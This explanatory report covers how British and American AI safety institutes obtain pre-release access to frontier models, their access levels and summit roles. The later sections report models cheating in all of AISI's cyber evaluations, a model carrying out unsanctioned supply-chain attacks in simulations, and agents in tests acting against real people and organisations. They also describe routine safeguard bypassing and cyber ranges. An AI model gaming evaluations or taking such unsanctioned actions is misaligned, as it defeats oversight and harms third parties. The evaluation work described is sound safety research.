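# How national AI safety institutes get to test frontier models before release, and how they shape international AI summits

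## What testing institutes, pre-deployment access and the AI summits are

An AI safety institute is a government body with technical staff that tests advanced AI models. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and five other jurisdictions had followed by October 2024. The institutes focus on frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far, and try to test them before release. Britain also hosted the first in a series of international AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Because Britain started both, some people think it has more influence over AI companies and other governments than its size alone would give it. Whether they are right depends on how institutes get access to models and who sets the summits' agendas.

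### What an institute does

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government bodies that focus on safety and have no regulatory powers. Their staff do research, help develop standards and cooperate with other governments, and all three activities centre on evaluations. In an evaluation, testers give a model tasks and record what it does. They may check whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or automate a cyberattack, whether it deceives its users, whether its safeguards hold when someone tries to get round them, and how much better a malicious person would do at a harmful task with its help.

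The institute then reports its findings, but it normally cannot stop a release. A committee document from the UK Parliament says the British institute "is not a regulator itself and will not determine government regulation". The trade association techUK (2024) told its members that the institute intends its results as early warnings of harm and does not label systems "safe" or "unsafe". A regulator can set binding rules and punish companies that break them. Among the early bodies, only the EU AI Office combines that role with testing. It is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

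Araujo and colleagues think the lack of formal regulatory powers has helped the institutes by sparing them the bureaucracy that comes with such powers and much of the political difficulty. But they also suspect that companies negotiate more readily with a government body than with a private tester, because a company that refuses may face stronger enforcement later.

The British body (AISI) began as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, during the week of the Paris summit, as Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* reported. It started in the science ministry and now belongs to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The American body, part of the standards agency NIST, was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and its initials have been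 CAISSI since autumn 2026.

### What access consists of

Pre-deployment access is permission for an outside body to test a model before its developer releases it. It can range from a few days with a chat window to weeks of work on the model's internals. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. For a government institute, it also matters how much help the developer's staff give and what the institute may publish.

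Testers who get no access before release must work with the commercial product. Its filters hide part of what the model can do, and usage limits may keep the number of trials too low for a reliable result. Anything dangerous they find is already available to the public.

For evaluators who get access before release, time is often the tightest constraint. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary companion to the AI Act, treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two models that the American company Anthropic released in 2025. Testers with three weeks or less usually have to rely on tests they already have, and cannot design new ones or repeat those that failed. A long window also has a drawback, because the developer may keep changing the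 model and the version tested may differ from the one the public receives.

Access also varies in depth. Through the ordinary interface, testers send questions and read answers, but when a model refuses, they can't easily tell whether it is unable to help or its developer trained it not to. A safeguards-reduced version, a copy with some or all refusals and filters removed, lets them tell the two apart. Reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, serve a similar purpose. Details of the safeguards help testers aim their attacks, and OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American institutes such details, including documented weaknesses and the scores their filters assign. Fine-tuning, or training the model further on the testers' own data, can bring out abilities that no prompt had revealed. Deeper access covers the activations, the values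 the network computes as it runs. The deepest access is to the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer.

Charnock and colleagues sort these possibilities into three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level above it in the table.

| Level | What testers can do | What the developer tells them | Time |
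|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Query the model, use a safeguards-reduced version, read reasoning traces, switch filters off | System prompt, dual-use topics in the training data, design of the filters, brief assertions about in-house tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Fine-tune on their own data, change how the model picks its words, see the probabilities behind them | Tool and run-time settings, detailed methods of the in-house tests | At least 20 business days |
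| AL3 (white-box) | Inspect and alter activations, fine-tune towards an objective of their own, examine the filters directly | Full reports and transcripts of in-house tests, breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

Even the lowest level, AL1, is demanding. It includes access to a version of the model with reduced safeguards, and the week that evaluators had with the two Claude models would be too short to meet it, even though Charnock and colleagues equate AL1 with what the Code calls "best practice". The levels are therefore more useful as terms for describing access than as an account of what companies provide. Charnock and colleagues also relied on public documents, and a government institute may have private arrangements that go further. They think developers could provide AL2 today, and they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed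 model.

AL3 in their sense does not require the developer to hand over the weights. Testers can work through a controlled interface, or on the developer's premises, while the model stays on the developer's servers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) borrows the three levels but includes full access to the weights in AL3. Two people who agree on "AL3 access" may therefore disagree about whether testers get full access to the weights, which is the question developers care about most.

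Staff support determines how far testers can use the access they have been promised. Somebody at the company has to set up accounts, watch for misuse and answer questions, and Charnock and colleagues suggest a dedicated liaison, as in audits in other industries. On publication, techUK reported that the British institute would release selected results, withhold proprietary or security-sensitive material and keep its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests. Outsiders therefore see only part of what the access produced, which makes it hard to compare one institute's access with another's.

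### Why developers hesitate

Developers fear that testing will expose what they have spent most to build. Charnock and colleagues describe several risks of giving testers access. A tester who sees the model's word probabilities can infer something about its size and architecture, and one who works with several companies may unintentionally carry know-how between them. A malicious tester could use a version of the model with reduced safeguards to prepare a cyberattack. Even testers acting in good faith may publish findings that embarrass the company.

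Hurel and colleagues tried to define these worries more precisely. Their paper comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, with support from Google, and draws on 39 experts from laboratories, evaluation groups, government and the security field. Its central element is an access–risk matrix, a grid that rates how much each type of access contributes to each type of harm. A high rating means the access is a main route to the harm, a medium rating means it makes the harm noticeably easier, and a low rating means it contributes little.

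Permission to alter a model's internals carries the most risk, with high ratings for tampering, bypassing safeguards, using the model to cause real-world harm, and access that outlasts its agreed term. Permission to read the internals rates high for theft and accidental exposure. Simple queries and evaluation results carry the lowest risk overall, though queries still rate high for bypassing safeguards. Queries also rate medium for theft, because someone who collects enough of a model's answers can train an imitation on them.

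I would not lean heavily on any single cell.

The ratings are expert judgments that Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and most of the real-world examples they give come from outside third-party testing. The closest example to such testing is Meta's LLaMA model, which the company gave to approved researchers in February 2023 and which then appeared in full, including its weights, on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues also studied only private evaluators and independent researchers, so the matrix applies to state institutes only by analogy. A state institute may guard secrets better than a small evaluation company does, but a foreign one may worry a developer's home government more.

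Charnock and colleagues believe that existing precautions (expiring accounts, controlled interfaces, non-disclosure agreements and on-site document rooms) can contain most of the security risk. None of these removes the harm caused by delay. Twenty business days is four working weeks, which is a long wait for a company that expects a rival's release next month.

### On what grounds a developer gives access

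The least binding basis for access is a public pledge. Before the Bletchley summit, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic committed to giving the British institute pre-release access to their latest models, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*. A company that breaks such a pledge faces no penalty, though it risks its reputation and perhaps some goodwill.

A voluntary agreement, such as a memorandum or a research contract, can specify when testing starts, how deep it goes and who may read the results, all of which a pledge leaves open. The American centre has worked under such agreements. No law requires a company to sign or renew one.

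A government can also ask companies for access without requiring it, as the US government does in its voluntary pre-release review of models with strong cyber capabilities. How free a company feels to decline depends on what else that government could do to it, so a request is harder to refuse when it comes from the government of the country where the company has its headquarters.

The remaining basis for access is statute, and the main example is the EU's AI Act. The Act's Code of Practice commits its signatories to giving independent evaluators "appropriate" access, but both Charnock and colleagues and Hurel and colleagues point out that it never defines the word. A company with a legal duty to give access can therefore still negotiate with evaluators over how deep that access goes.

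### The summits and the order of events

The AI summits bring together heads of government, ministers, companies and researchers, and a different country has hosted each one. The host sets most of the agenda, decides who attends and proposes the text for signature. France, for instance, turned the "AI Safety Summit" into an "AI Action Summit" and gave more attention to innovation.

A host settles much of a summit in advance, as preparations for the next one, in Geneva, show. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reported that the Swiss government has fixed the strategic direction, chosen Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to carry it out, and set aside almost 6 million francs. The summit's two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI, according to NDTV's *Geneva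 To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

The table lists the summits alongside the institutes founded up to October 2024. The exact founding date of Britain's institute comes from Digital Policy Alert's *Established AI Safety Institute*.

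| Date | Institutes | Summits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Britain establishes its institute (2 November); the United States announces its own | Bletchley Park, 1–2 November | Digital Policy Alert; Araujo and colleagues |
| Early 2024 | Japan founds an institute (February); the EU launches its AI Office | | Araujo and colleagues |
| May 2024 | Singapore designates its Digital Trust Centre as its institute | Seoul | Araujo and colleagues |
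| By October 2024 | Canada and France have comparable bodies | | Araujo and colleagues |
| February 2025 | Britain renames its institute | Paris | Computing |
| February 2026 | | New Delhi | Swissinfo |
| 21–22 June 2027 | | Geneva (planned) | NDTV |

### The early-mover claim and its rivals

The British government has made a version of the claim itself. In May 2024 it released Inspect, its software for testing models. Its announcement, *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*, presented Britain as the founder of the world's first state-backed AI safety institute and offered the software to everyone else, in the hope of "a consistent approach to AI safety evaluations around the world". This suggests how an early start might work, since others may adopt the first tools built, and developers may get used to dealing with the people who came first.

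To be testable, a claim of early-mover advantage has to mean that a country has influence because it built its institute first, beyond what its money, skills, allies and companies would have brought it anyway. Separating the effect of timing from these other factors is hard. Britain and the United States announced their institutes in the same month, but in 2024 Araujo and colleagues counted about £100 million and dozens of researchers on the British side, against $10 million and around a dozen staff on the American. Any lead Britain had over the United States at that point is very unlikely to have come from starting earlier. The United States, for its part, had most of the leading developers.

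Access to models and influence over summits are also separate prizes, and a country may win one without the other. For the early-mover claim and its four rivals, these are the patterns to look for:

- Early start: among countries with similar money, skills, allies and companies, those that founded institutes sooner have better access and more say, and keep both after the others catch up.
- Technical capacity: access goes to institutes with the staff, computing power and tests that developers find useful, and a well-equipped latecomer soon draws level.
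- Home-state leverage: developers cooperate most closely with the government of the country where they are based, and foreign institutes lose access when that government objects.
- Legal power: access improves when a binding duty takes effect, whatever the institute's age.
- The host's control of the programme: the summit agenda changes with the host, including when the host has no early institute of its own.

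## Britain: from a summit pledge to regular testing

The early-mover claim rests mostly on Britain, the first country to get leading developers to promise access to unreleased models. About a year passed before one of those developers publicly confirmed that Britain had tested a named model before its release. The delay suggests that Britain needed more than an early start to turn the promise into prompt testing.

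### A promise without terms

In May 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. According to Time's *Ground zero for AI safety* (2025), Sunak moved a polite conversation from economic opportunity to risk, and got all three to agree to let his government test their latest models before release. A government taskforce, set up a month earlier and modelled on the COVID-19 vaccine unit, would do the testing.

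Sunak announced the deal and £100 million for the taskforce on 12 June, in *PM London Tech Week speech* (Sunak, 2023). He said the companies had committed to "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". This wording is looser than the agreement Time describes, because a company could give "priority" access to a model already on sale and still claim to have met the commitment.

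A week later, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that nobody outside knew what the companies had agreed to share. Officials didn't know either, because they had negotiated the wording with the companies but none of the technical details, as Time reported. They might get the weights, a copy of the model on government hardware secure enough for questions about classified subjects, or a link to a model on the company's own computers, where the company could watch the tests. The government asked for the weights, but the companies refused outright, partly because giving them to one government would make it harder to refuse the next.

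The taskforce's chair was Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had backed Anthropic early. He told The New York Times that he sold his stake after he joined (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). AISI later said that the science ministry employed one AI researcher in June 2023. By the end of October the taskforce had hired leaders from OpenAI and tripled its research capacity, AISI reported, though from a low base.

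At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the promise became wider and more precise. Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit* listed nine companies that agreed to government tests before and after deployment: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Ten countries and the EU joined them. The pledge still had no legal backing. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told MPs she did not expect an AI bill in that session and pointed to government spending and the "landmark agreement around pre-deployment testing".

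### The dispute of early 2024

On 5 February 2024, AISI announced that it had begun testing models before deployment. China Daily relayed a Financial Times report from that month in which people close to the companies stressed that no test result could legally oblige them to change or delay a product. They also wanted AISI to work faster. Hogarth replied on LinkedIn that the companies had agreed to tests before release and that AISI was "putting that into practice". A government spokesperson said testing was already under way.

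That spring Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared models with AISI before deployment and that only Google DeepMind had, according to a summary in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. The newsletter gave the example of Claude 3, which Anthropic had just released and which was then the most powerful model available to the public. The Ada Lovelace Institute also said that three of the four developers had not shared their models, and described the voluntary agreements as fraying.

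The government and its critics could both have been right, because testing had started but apparently with only one company. Three people later told Time that AISI had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before its release, and two of them said the test found no significant risks beyond those already known.

Google DeepMind may have cooperated more than the other developers because its headquarters are in London. This fits the idea that developers cooperate most with the government of the country where they are based, but Google DeepMind belongs to an American company, and one case is weak evidence. AISI's capacity may also have mattered. If the companies' complaints about speed were sincere, a larger and faster team should have brought more access. AISI grew and then got more access, but several other things changed in the same months, so its growth may not have been the cause.

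### Which models AISI saw in time

The next confirmed test came in June 2024. Anthropic stated in its model card that AISI had tested a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared the results with the American institute. The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, which quotes the card, argues that AISI probably had the shallowest possible access, since Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. That inference from Anthropic's silence is suggestive at best. Google DeepMind had given outside testers deeper access, letting them turn down or switch off safety features.

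Two joint tests with the American institute followed, one on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one on o1. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* confirms the first, and OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) confirms the second but omits the results.

By then, these companies were dealing with two governments. Britain and the United States had agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them, according to AISI, and in August the American institute signed its own agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, Time reported. The first confirmed British test of an unreleased OpenAI model came after OpenAI's agreement with the American institute. But Britain tested Anthropic's model in June, before Anthropic had signed such an agreement, so American influence can't explain all of the access Britain got.

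In November 2024, AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* reported that AISI had evaluated 16 models. Two months later, Time could confirm that AISI had seen "at least three" frontier models before launch. Most of the 16 may well have reached AISI only after release. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes testing after release as a way to watch models in ordinary use and to build a baseline for judging new ones. AISI can test models whose weights anyone can download without the developer giving it access. In July 2026, it compared two of these, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models and found the two were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

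Pre-release access had become more regular by then. AISI received an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. The New York Times reported that the company kept the model from the public for fear of what it could do to computer networks, and that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed in September, according to a government statement relayed in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

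| Model | Did AISI test it before release? | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | Yes | Three unnamed people, in Time |
| Claude 3 | No | Center for AI Safety, relaying Politico |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | Yes, a near-final version | Anthropic, quoted in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded, October 2024 | Yes, with the American institute | Anthropic |
| o1, December 2024 | Yes, with the American institute | OpenAI |
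| Claude Opus 4.5, 2025 | Yes, a pre-release snapshot | AISI |
| Mythos, April 2026 | Yes, while Anthropic withheld it from the public | The New York Times |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Yes | Cabinet Office, quoted in The Next Web |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | No | Financial Times, relayed by The Next Web |

### What developers get in return

A company that gives AISI access to an unreleased model gets a second team looking for faults, free of charge, before its customers find them. AISI presents itself as a "constructive partner" whose feedback on specific attacks helps developers strengthen their safeguards. It also claims an advantage over private testers because, as a state body, it can design tests using sensitive knowledge about weapons and who wants them. Testers often need that knowledge to work out how a model might help someone build a weapon.

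The director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, sits on AISI's advisory board, as AISI announced in May 2024. Adam Beaumont, AISI's interim director two years later, had been a senior AI officer at GCHQ. AISI's change of name in February 2025 brought its work closer to the security side of government. According to the press release quoted in Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*, AISI would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

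Speed is also part of the offer. AISI set out three tiers of testing in October 2024, which it called a work in progress:

- Light: automated tests that take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. They cover a lot of ground but give low confidence that AISI has seen the most a model can do.
- Standard: one to two weeks of tests with more manual work, including new attacks on the safeguards, when the light tests suggest a relevant jump in ability.
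- Elevated: several weeks of work by outside experts and sometimes trials with human volunteers, when the jump is large or the earlier results are worrying.

Only the light and standard tiers fit comfortably within the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice treats as appropriate. The most worrying models need the longest testing periods, but nothing requires developers to grant them.

Britain has spent more than most countries on this work. AISI had over 30 technical researchers by May 2024, up from one a year earlier. On 20 May 2024 it announced an office in San Francisco, saying this would let it hire there and work closely with the American institute. In May 2026 The New York Times reported that AISI had roughly 100 employees and £360 million of government backing, while the American centre was to receive about $10 million that year. The £360 million is presumably a total over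 several years, so the two figures are not directly comparable. AISI has since said that it receives £66 million per financial year, employs more than 100 technical staff and has priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities.

Staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, a high salary for a British official, but some turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Many came from those companies, and CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* credits the hiring with building trust between AISI and the laboratories. It could also make AISI's staff more sympathetic to their former employers than an outsider would be. Hogarth addressed the financial side of this concern in his own case by selling his Anthropic shares.

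### One test from start to finish

The joint test of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows how pre-release access worked once AISI had it. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the two institutes then called themselves, published a long technical report on the test, and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* summarises the findings.

Anthropic gave both institutes access before the release on 22 October 2024, for what the institutes call "a limited period". They don't say how many days it lasted. The methods they list are questions, tasks with software tools, probing by experts and attempts to defeat the safeguards. All of these involve sending the model text and reading its replies, which Charnock and colleagues would class as black-box work.

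For the tasks that used tools, the testers ran the model as an agent. Their software sent it a description of the task and the available tools. The model proposed an action, and the software carried it out inside an isolated virtual machine and sent back the result. This repeated until the model solved the task or ran out of steps.

The testers first ran a set of practice tasks and read the results by hand to find faults in their setup that might make the model seem weaker than it was. After correcting the prompts and environments, they ran the full set, reviewed the results, fixed a few remaining bugs and wrote up their findings. Each institute ran its own tests, and both gave Anthropic their first findings before the release. The report became public on 19 November, four weeks after the model's release.

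For comparison they ran the same tests on the previous version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on two OpenAI models, o1-preview and GPT-4o.

| Test | Institute | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cyber challenges | American | 32.5% | 35% |
| 29 cyber tasks at the level of a technical non-expert | British | 90% | 82% |
| 14 cyber tasks at the level of an apprentice | British | 36% | 29% |
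| Improving machine-learning models | American | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering | British | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning | British | 47% | 35% |

The cyber figures give the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. With 14 tasks, the gap between 36% and 29% is a single task. The institutes calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the task scores by the square root of the number of tasks, which gives about 13 percentage points for a score of 36% on 14 tasks. The upgraded model may have been better at apprentice-level work, but this test had too few tasks to establish that.

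British testers also gave the model human help on three tasks it had failed, to see how much help it would need. It still didn't complete any of them.

Both institutes found that they could bypass the model's safeguards, and Britain's AISI could do so routinely using public and private attacks. The American institute also used multiple-choice questions to test the model on practical biology. The model performed well below human experts in most categories, though it sometimes beat them when it had specialist software. AISI did not publish its own biology results.

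The institutes acknowledged that they had tested a pre-deployment version of the model in only a few fields, with one basic agent design, and had spent far less than it would cost to pay a person to do the same work. Users with more time would probably get better performance from it. The institutes wrote that their findings should not be read as showing whether the model was "safe or appropriate for release". Anthropic could learn about particular weaknesses from the results, but they couldn't have supported a decision to stop the launch.

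The o1 test in December followed almost the same routine, but the institutes received a version that lacked some of the public model's safeguards and had trouble using tools, so they had to adapt their agents to it (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They found o1 largely on a par with the comparison models, except that it solved three cryptography challenges that none of the others could. The official accounts differ on one British result. The technical report gives o1 a score of 46% on apprentice-level cyber tasks, level with the best comparison model, while NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* gives it 36%, ten points behind. With so few tasks, the difference hardly changes the picture of o1, but it is a reminder of how quickly the institutes were working, since they published 13 days after the release.

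### The cyber ranges

By 2026 short challenges of this kind were too easy for the best models, and AISI had moved on to cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model has to carry out an attack from beginning to end. In early 2026 AISI reported on seven models it had tested on two of its own ranges.

One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would usually take a skilled human about 20 hours. The New York Times reported that in the spring of 2026 models from Anthropic and OpenAI completed it much faster. AISI described OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the second model to solve one of its simulations from end to end. The first was evidently Mythos, which AISI had tested in April.

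"Zero Energy", whose results AISI published later in 2026, was meant to be much harder. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the branch of GCHQ that advises British organisations on cyber defence, helped review its design. The work took five months, but AISI wrote that the simulation "was solved the first time we used it", as quoted in The Jakarta Post.

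Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
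| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every run | | |

The Jakarta Post reports a time of "just over five hours" for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may refer to its fastest run. Either way, the newer model completed the task in about a third of the older model's time and at less than half the cost.

Some of AISI's caveats make the result less alarming. No person or AI system was defending the network, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' stronger protections for technical reasons. The systems lacked the latest security updates, and a mistake in the setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The fictional company also kept everything on its own premises, which few real companies do. But AISI also noted that the models might have done more with better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering them, and it called the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That seems right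 for what the models can do in such a network, but it doesn't follow that they would do as well against a company with a competent security team. Peter Haigh of the NCSC similarly warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could get into some share of British company networks unaided.

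In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so interpreting a success rate from them requires checking how the model succeeded.

The ranges are strong evidence of AISI's capacity. Few bodies outside the AI companies could build a test like "Zero Energy" and have a national cyber agency examine it. The models also ran with their safeguards disabled, which normally requires the developer's cooperation if the model is closed. This is deeper access than the forum post on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had inferred for June 2024. But a test that took five months to build could not separate the best models from one another the first time it was used, so AISI will have to keep spending to have something that developers want.

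### What the agreements cover

AISI now has arrangements with four large developers. CEPA reported in August 2026 that OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all reached agreements with it and shared frontier models before deployment. The public descriptions are short:

- Google DeepMind: a research memorandum announced on 11 December 2025, which expanded an existing collaboration.
- Microsoft: a partnership announced on 5 May 2026, covering evaluation of high-risk capabilities, tests of safeguards, and research on how society can withstand the effects of AI.
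- OpenAI and Anthropic: what AISI called "ongoing voluntary collaborations" in September 2025, aimed at making their models more secure.

These descriptions list subjects for joint work but don't commit a developer to a number of days, a depth of access or even a test of its next model. It is also unclear how much the companies tell AISI about how they build their models. AISI claims "privileged access to their development approaches", but The New York Times reported in May 2026 that AISI's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained and created. AISI may see how a company approaches safety without seeing how it trains a model, or the arrangements may have changed since May.

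### Does goodwill soften the findings?

Critics see a risk in AISI's friendly relations with developers. Time argued that Britain has little legal power over the American companies and that its government has reason not to annoy them because it wants their investment. AISI often withholds both its results and the developer's response. When it publishes nothing about a model, outsiders can't tell whether it found no problems, found something too dangerous to publish, or wanted to avoid embarrassing a partner.

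AISI responds that many of its results contain sensitive material. This is plausible for the missing biology results, since a precise account of what a model can do for a would-be poisoner might itself help one. AISI has been less reassuring about its independence. In November 2024 it welcomed the government's plan to establish it in law as a critical step towards "the power and independence required" for its work, which comes close to admitting that it did not yet have enough of either. Eighteen months later, The New York Times still described it as having no regulatory power.

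AISI is critical in what it does publish. According to its own summary of its results, it has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. That finding does little harm to any single company, so criticism of a named developer is better evidence that AISI will publish unwelcome results. On 28 September 2026, weeks after testing GPT-6 Astra before its release, AISI reported that in simulations the model carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had. It has also disclosed an incident in which agents in its own tests acted against real people and organisations. AISI would probably not have published either finding if it were mainly anxious to please.

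The evidence that developers change their models after a test is weaker. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks safeguards, told The New York Times that companies try to fix what his team finds and report back: "They actually strengthen their system with us." His team had recently broken the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. AISI also found that one model took 40 times as much expert effort to break as another released six months earlier. This fits Davies's account, but developers also have their own safety teams and other outside testers, who may have made the difference. Davies was also talking about repairs to safeguards, which cost a company much less than postponing a launch.

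Goodwill probably affects which models AISI gets to see more than what it writes about them. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, reported that civil society groups thought Google DeepMind was failing in its public commitments through a new way of releasing models, while OpenAI and Anthropic were cultivating closer relations with the testing bodies. A year later, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The British government did not criticise the company directly, according to The Next Web, and its spokesperson said AISI continued to work closely with industry partners, "including Anthropic".

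## The United States: voluntary agreements and the 30-day review

The United States announced its testing centre in the same month as Britain but has given it a fraction of the money Britain has given its own. The US centre still has agreements with five leading developers, one more than Britain's. All five are American or American-owned, and the government that asks them for access also buys their products and controls what they may export. Those powers belong to the White House and the cabinet departments, not to the centre. In June 2026 the White House ordered a second review, in which an intelligence agency makes the main decision.

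### The agreements of August 2024

On 29 August 2024 the centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set out how the centre would receive the company's major new models before and after their public release. The centre and the companies would also research together how to measure capabilities and risks, and how to reduce the risks. The centre planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies, and the joint tests of late 2024 followed.

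These memoranda are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The announcement didn't define a "major" model or specify how many days the testers would have or how deep their access would be. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, adds that the agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier developers.

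The centre owed its existence to an executive order (a set of presidential instructions to federal agencies) that Joe Biden had signed in October 2023. Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, but the centre survived. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". CAISI would still sign voluntary agreements and test models, with a focus on "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It would also look for backdoors in foreign systems and defend American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. Defending a country's commercial interests abroad is an unusual task for a testing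 body.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI

On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says they cover testing before release, assessment afterwards and joint research. Developers "frequently" supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, where officials can use secret knowledge they couldn't put on a company's servers. Staff from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts the centre convenes.

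This is a fuller description of access than the centre gave in 2024. It matches the lowest of Charnock and colleagues' three levels, except that NIST gives no length of time. NIST doesn't mention fine-tuning or any view of a model's internals, though the agreements may allow both.

By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST gives this figure after mentioning testing both before and after release, so it's unclear how many of the evaluations took place before release. The figure also isn't comparable with the 16 models that Britain's AISI had evaluated by November 2024, because NIST counted evaluations rather than models and the two counts were 18 months apart.

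NIST also announced that the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. Officials did not disclose which terms had changed or which models the centre had tested, according to Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*, a Romanian report that draws on Euronews. But OpenAI confirmed that it had given the government GPT-5.5 for national-security testing before its public release.

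Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. But White House officials soon told the centre to take down the announcement, according to people quoted in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story republished by Hindustan Times. The administration was preparing an executive order on the same subject that would give the centre a much smaller role.

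### The draft with a 90-day window

Anthropic's Mythos, which could carry out cyberattacks, had disrupted the administration's hands-off approach that spring. On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an order the next afternoon. Lawfare reported that the White House canceled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air. Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China, according to CBS News.

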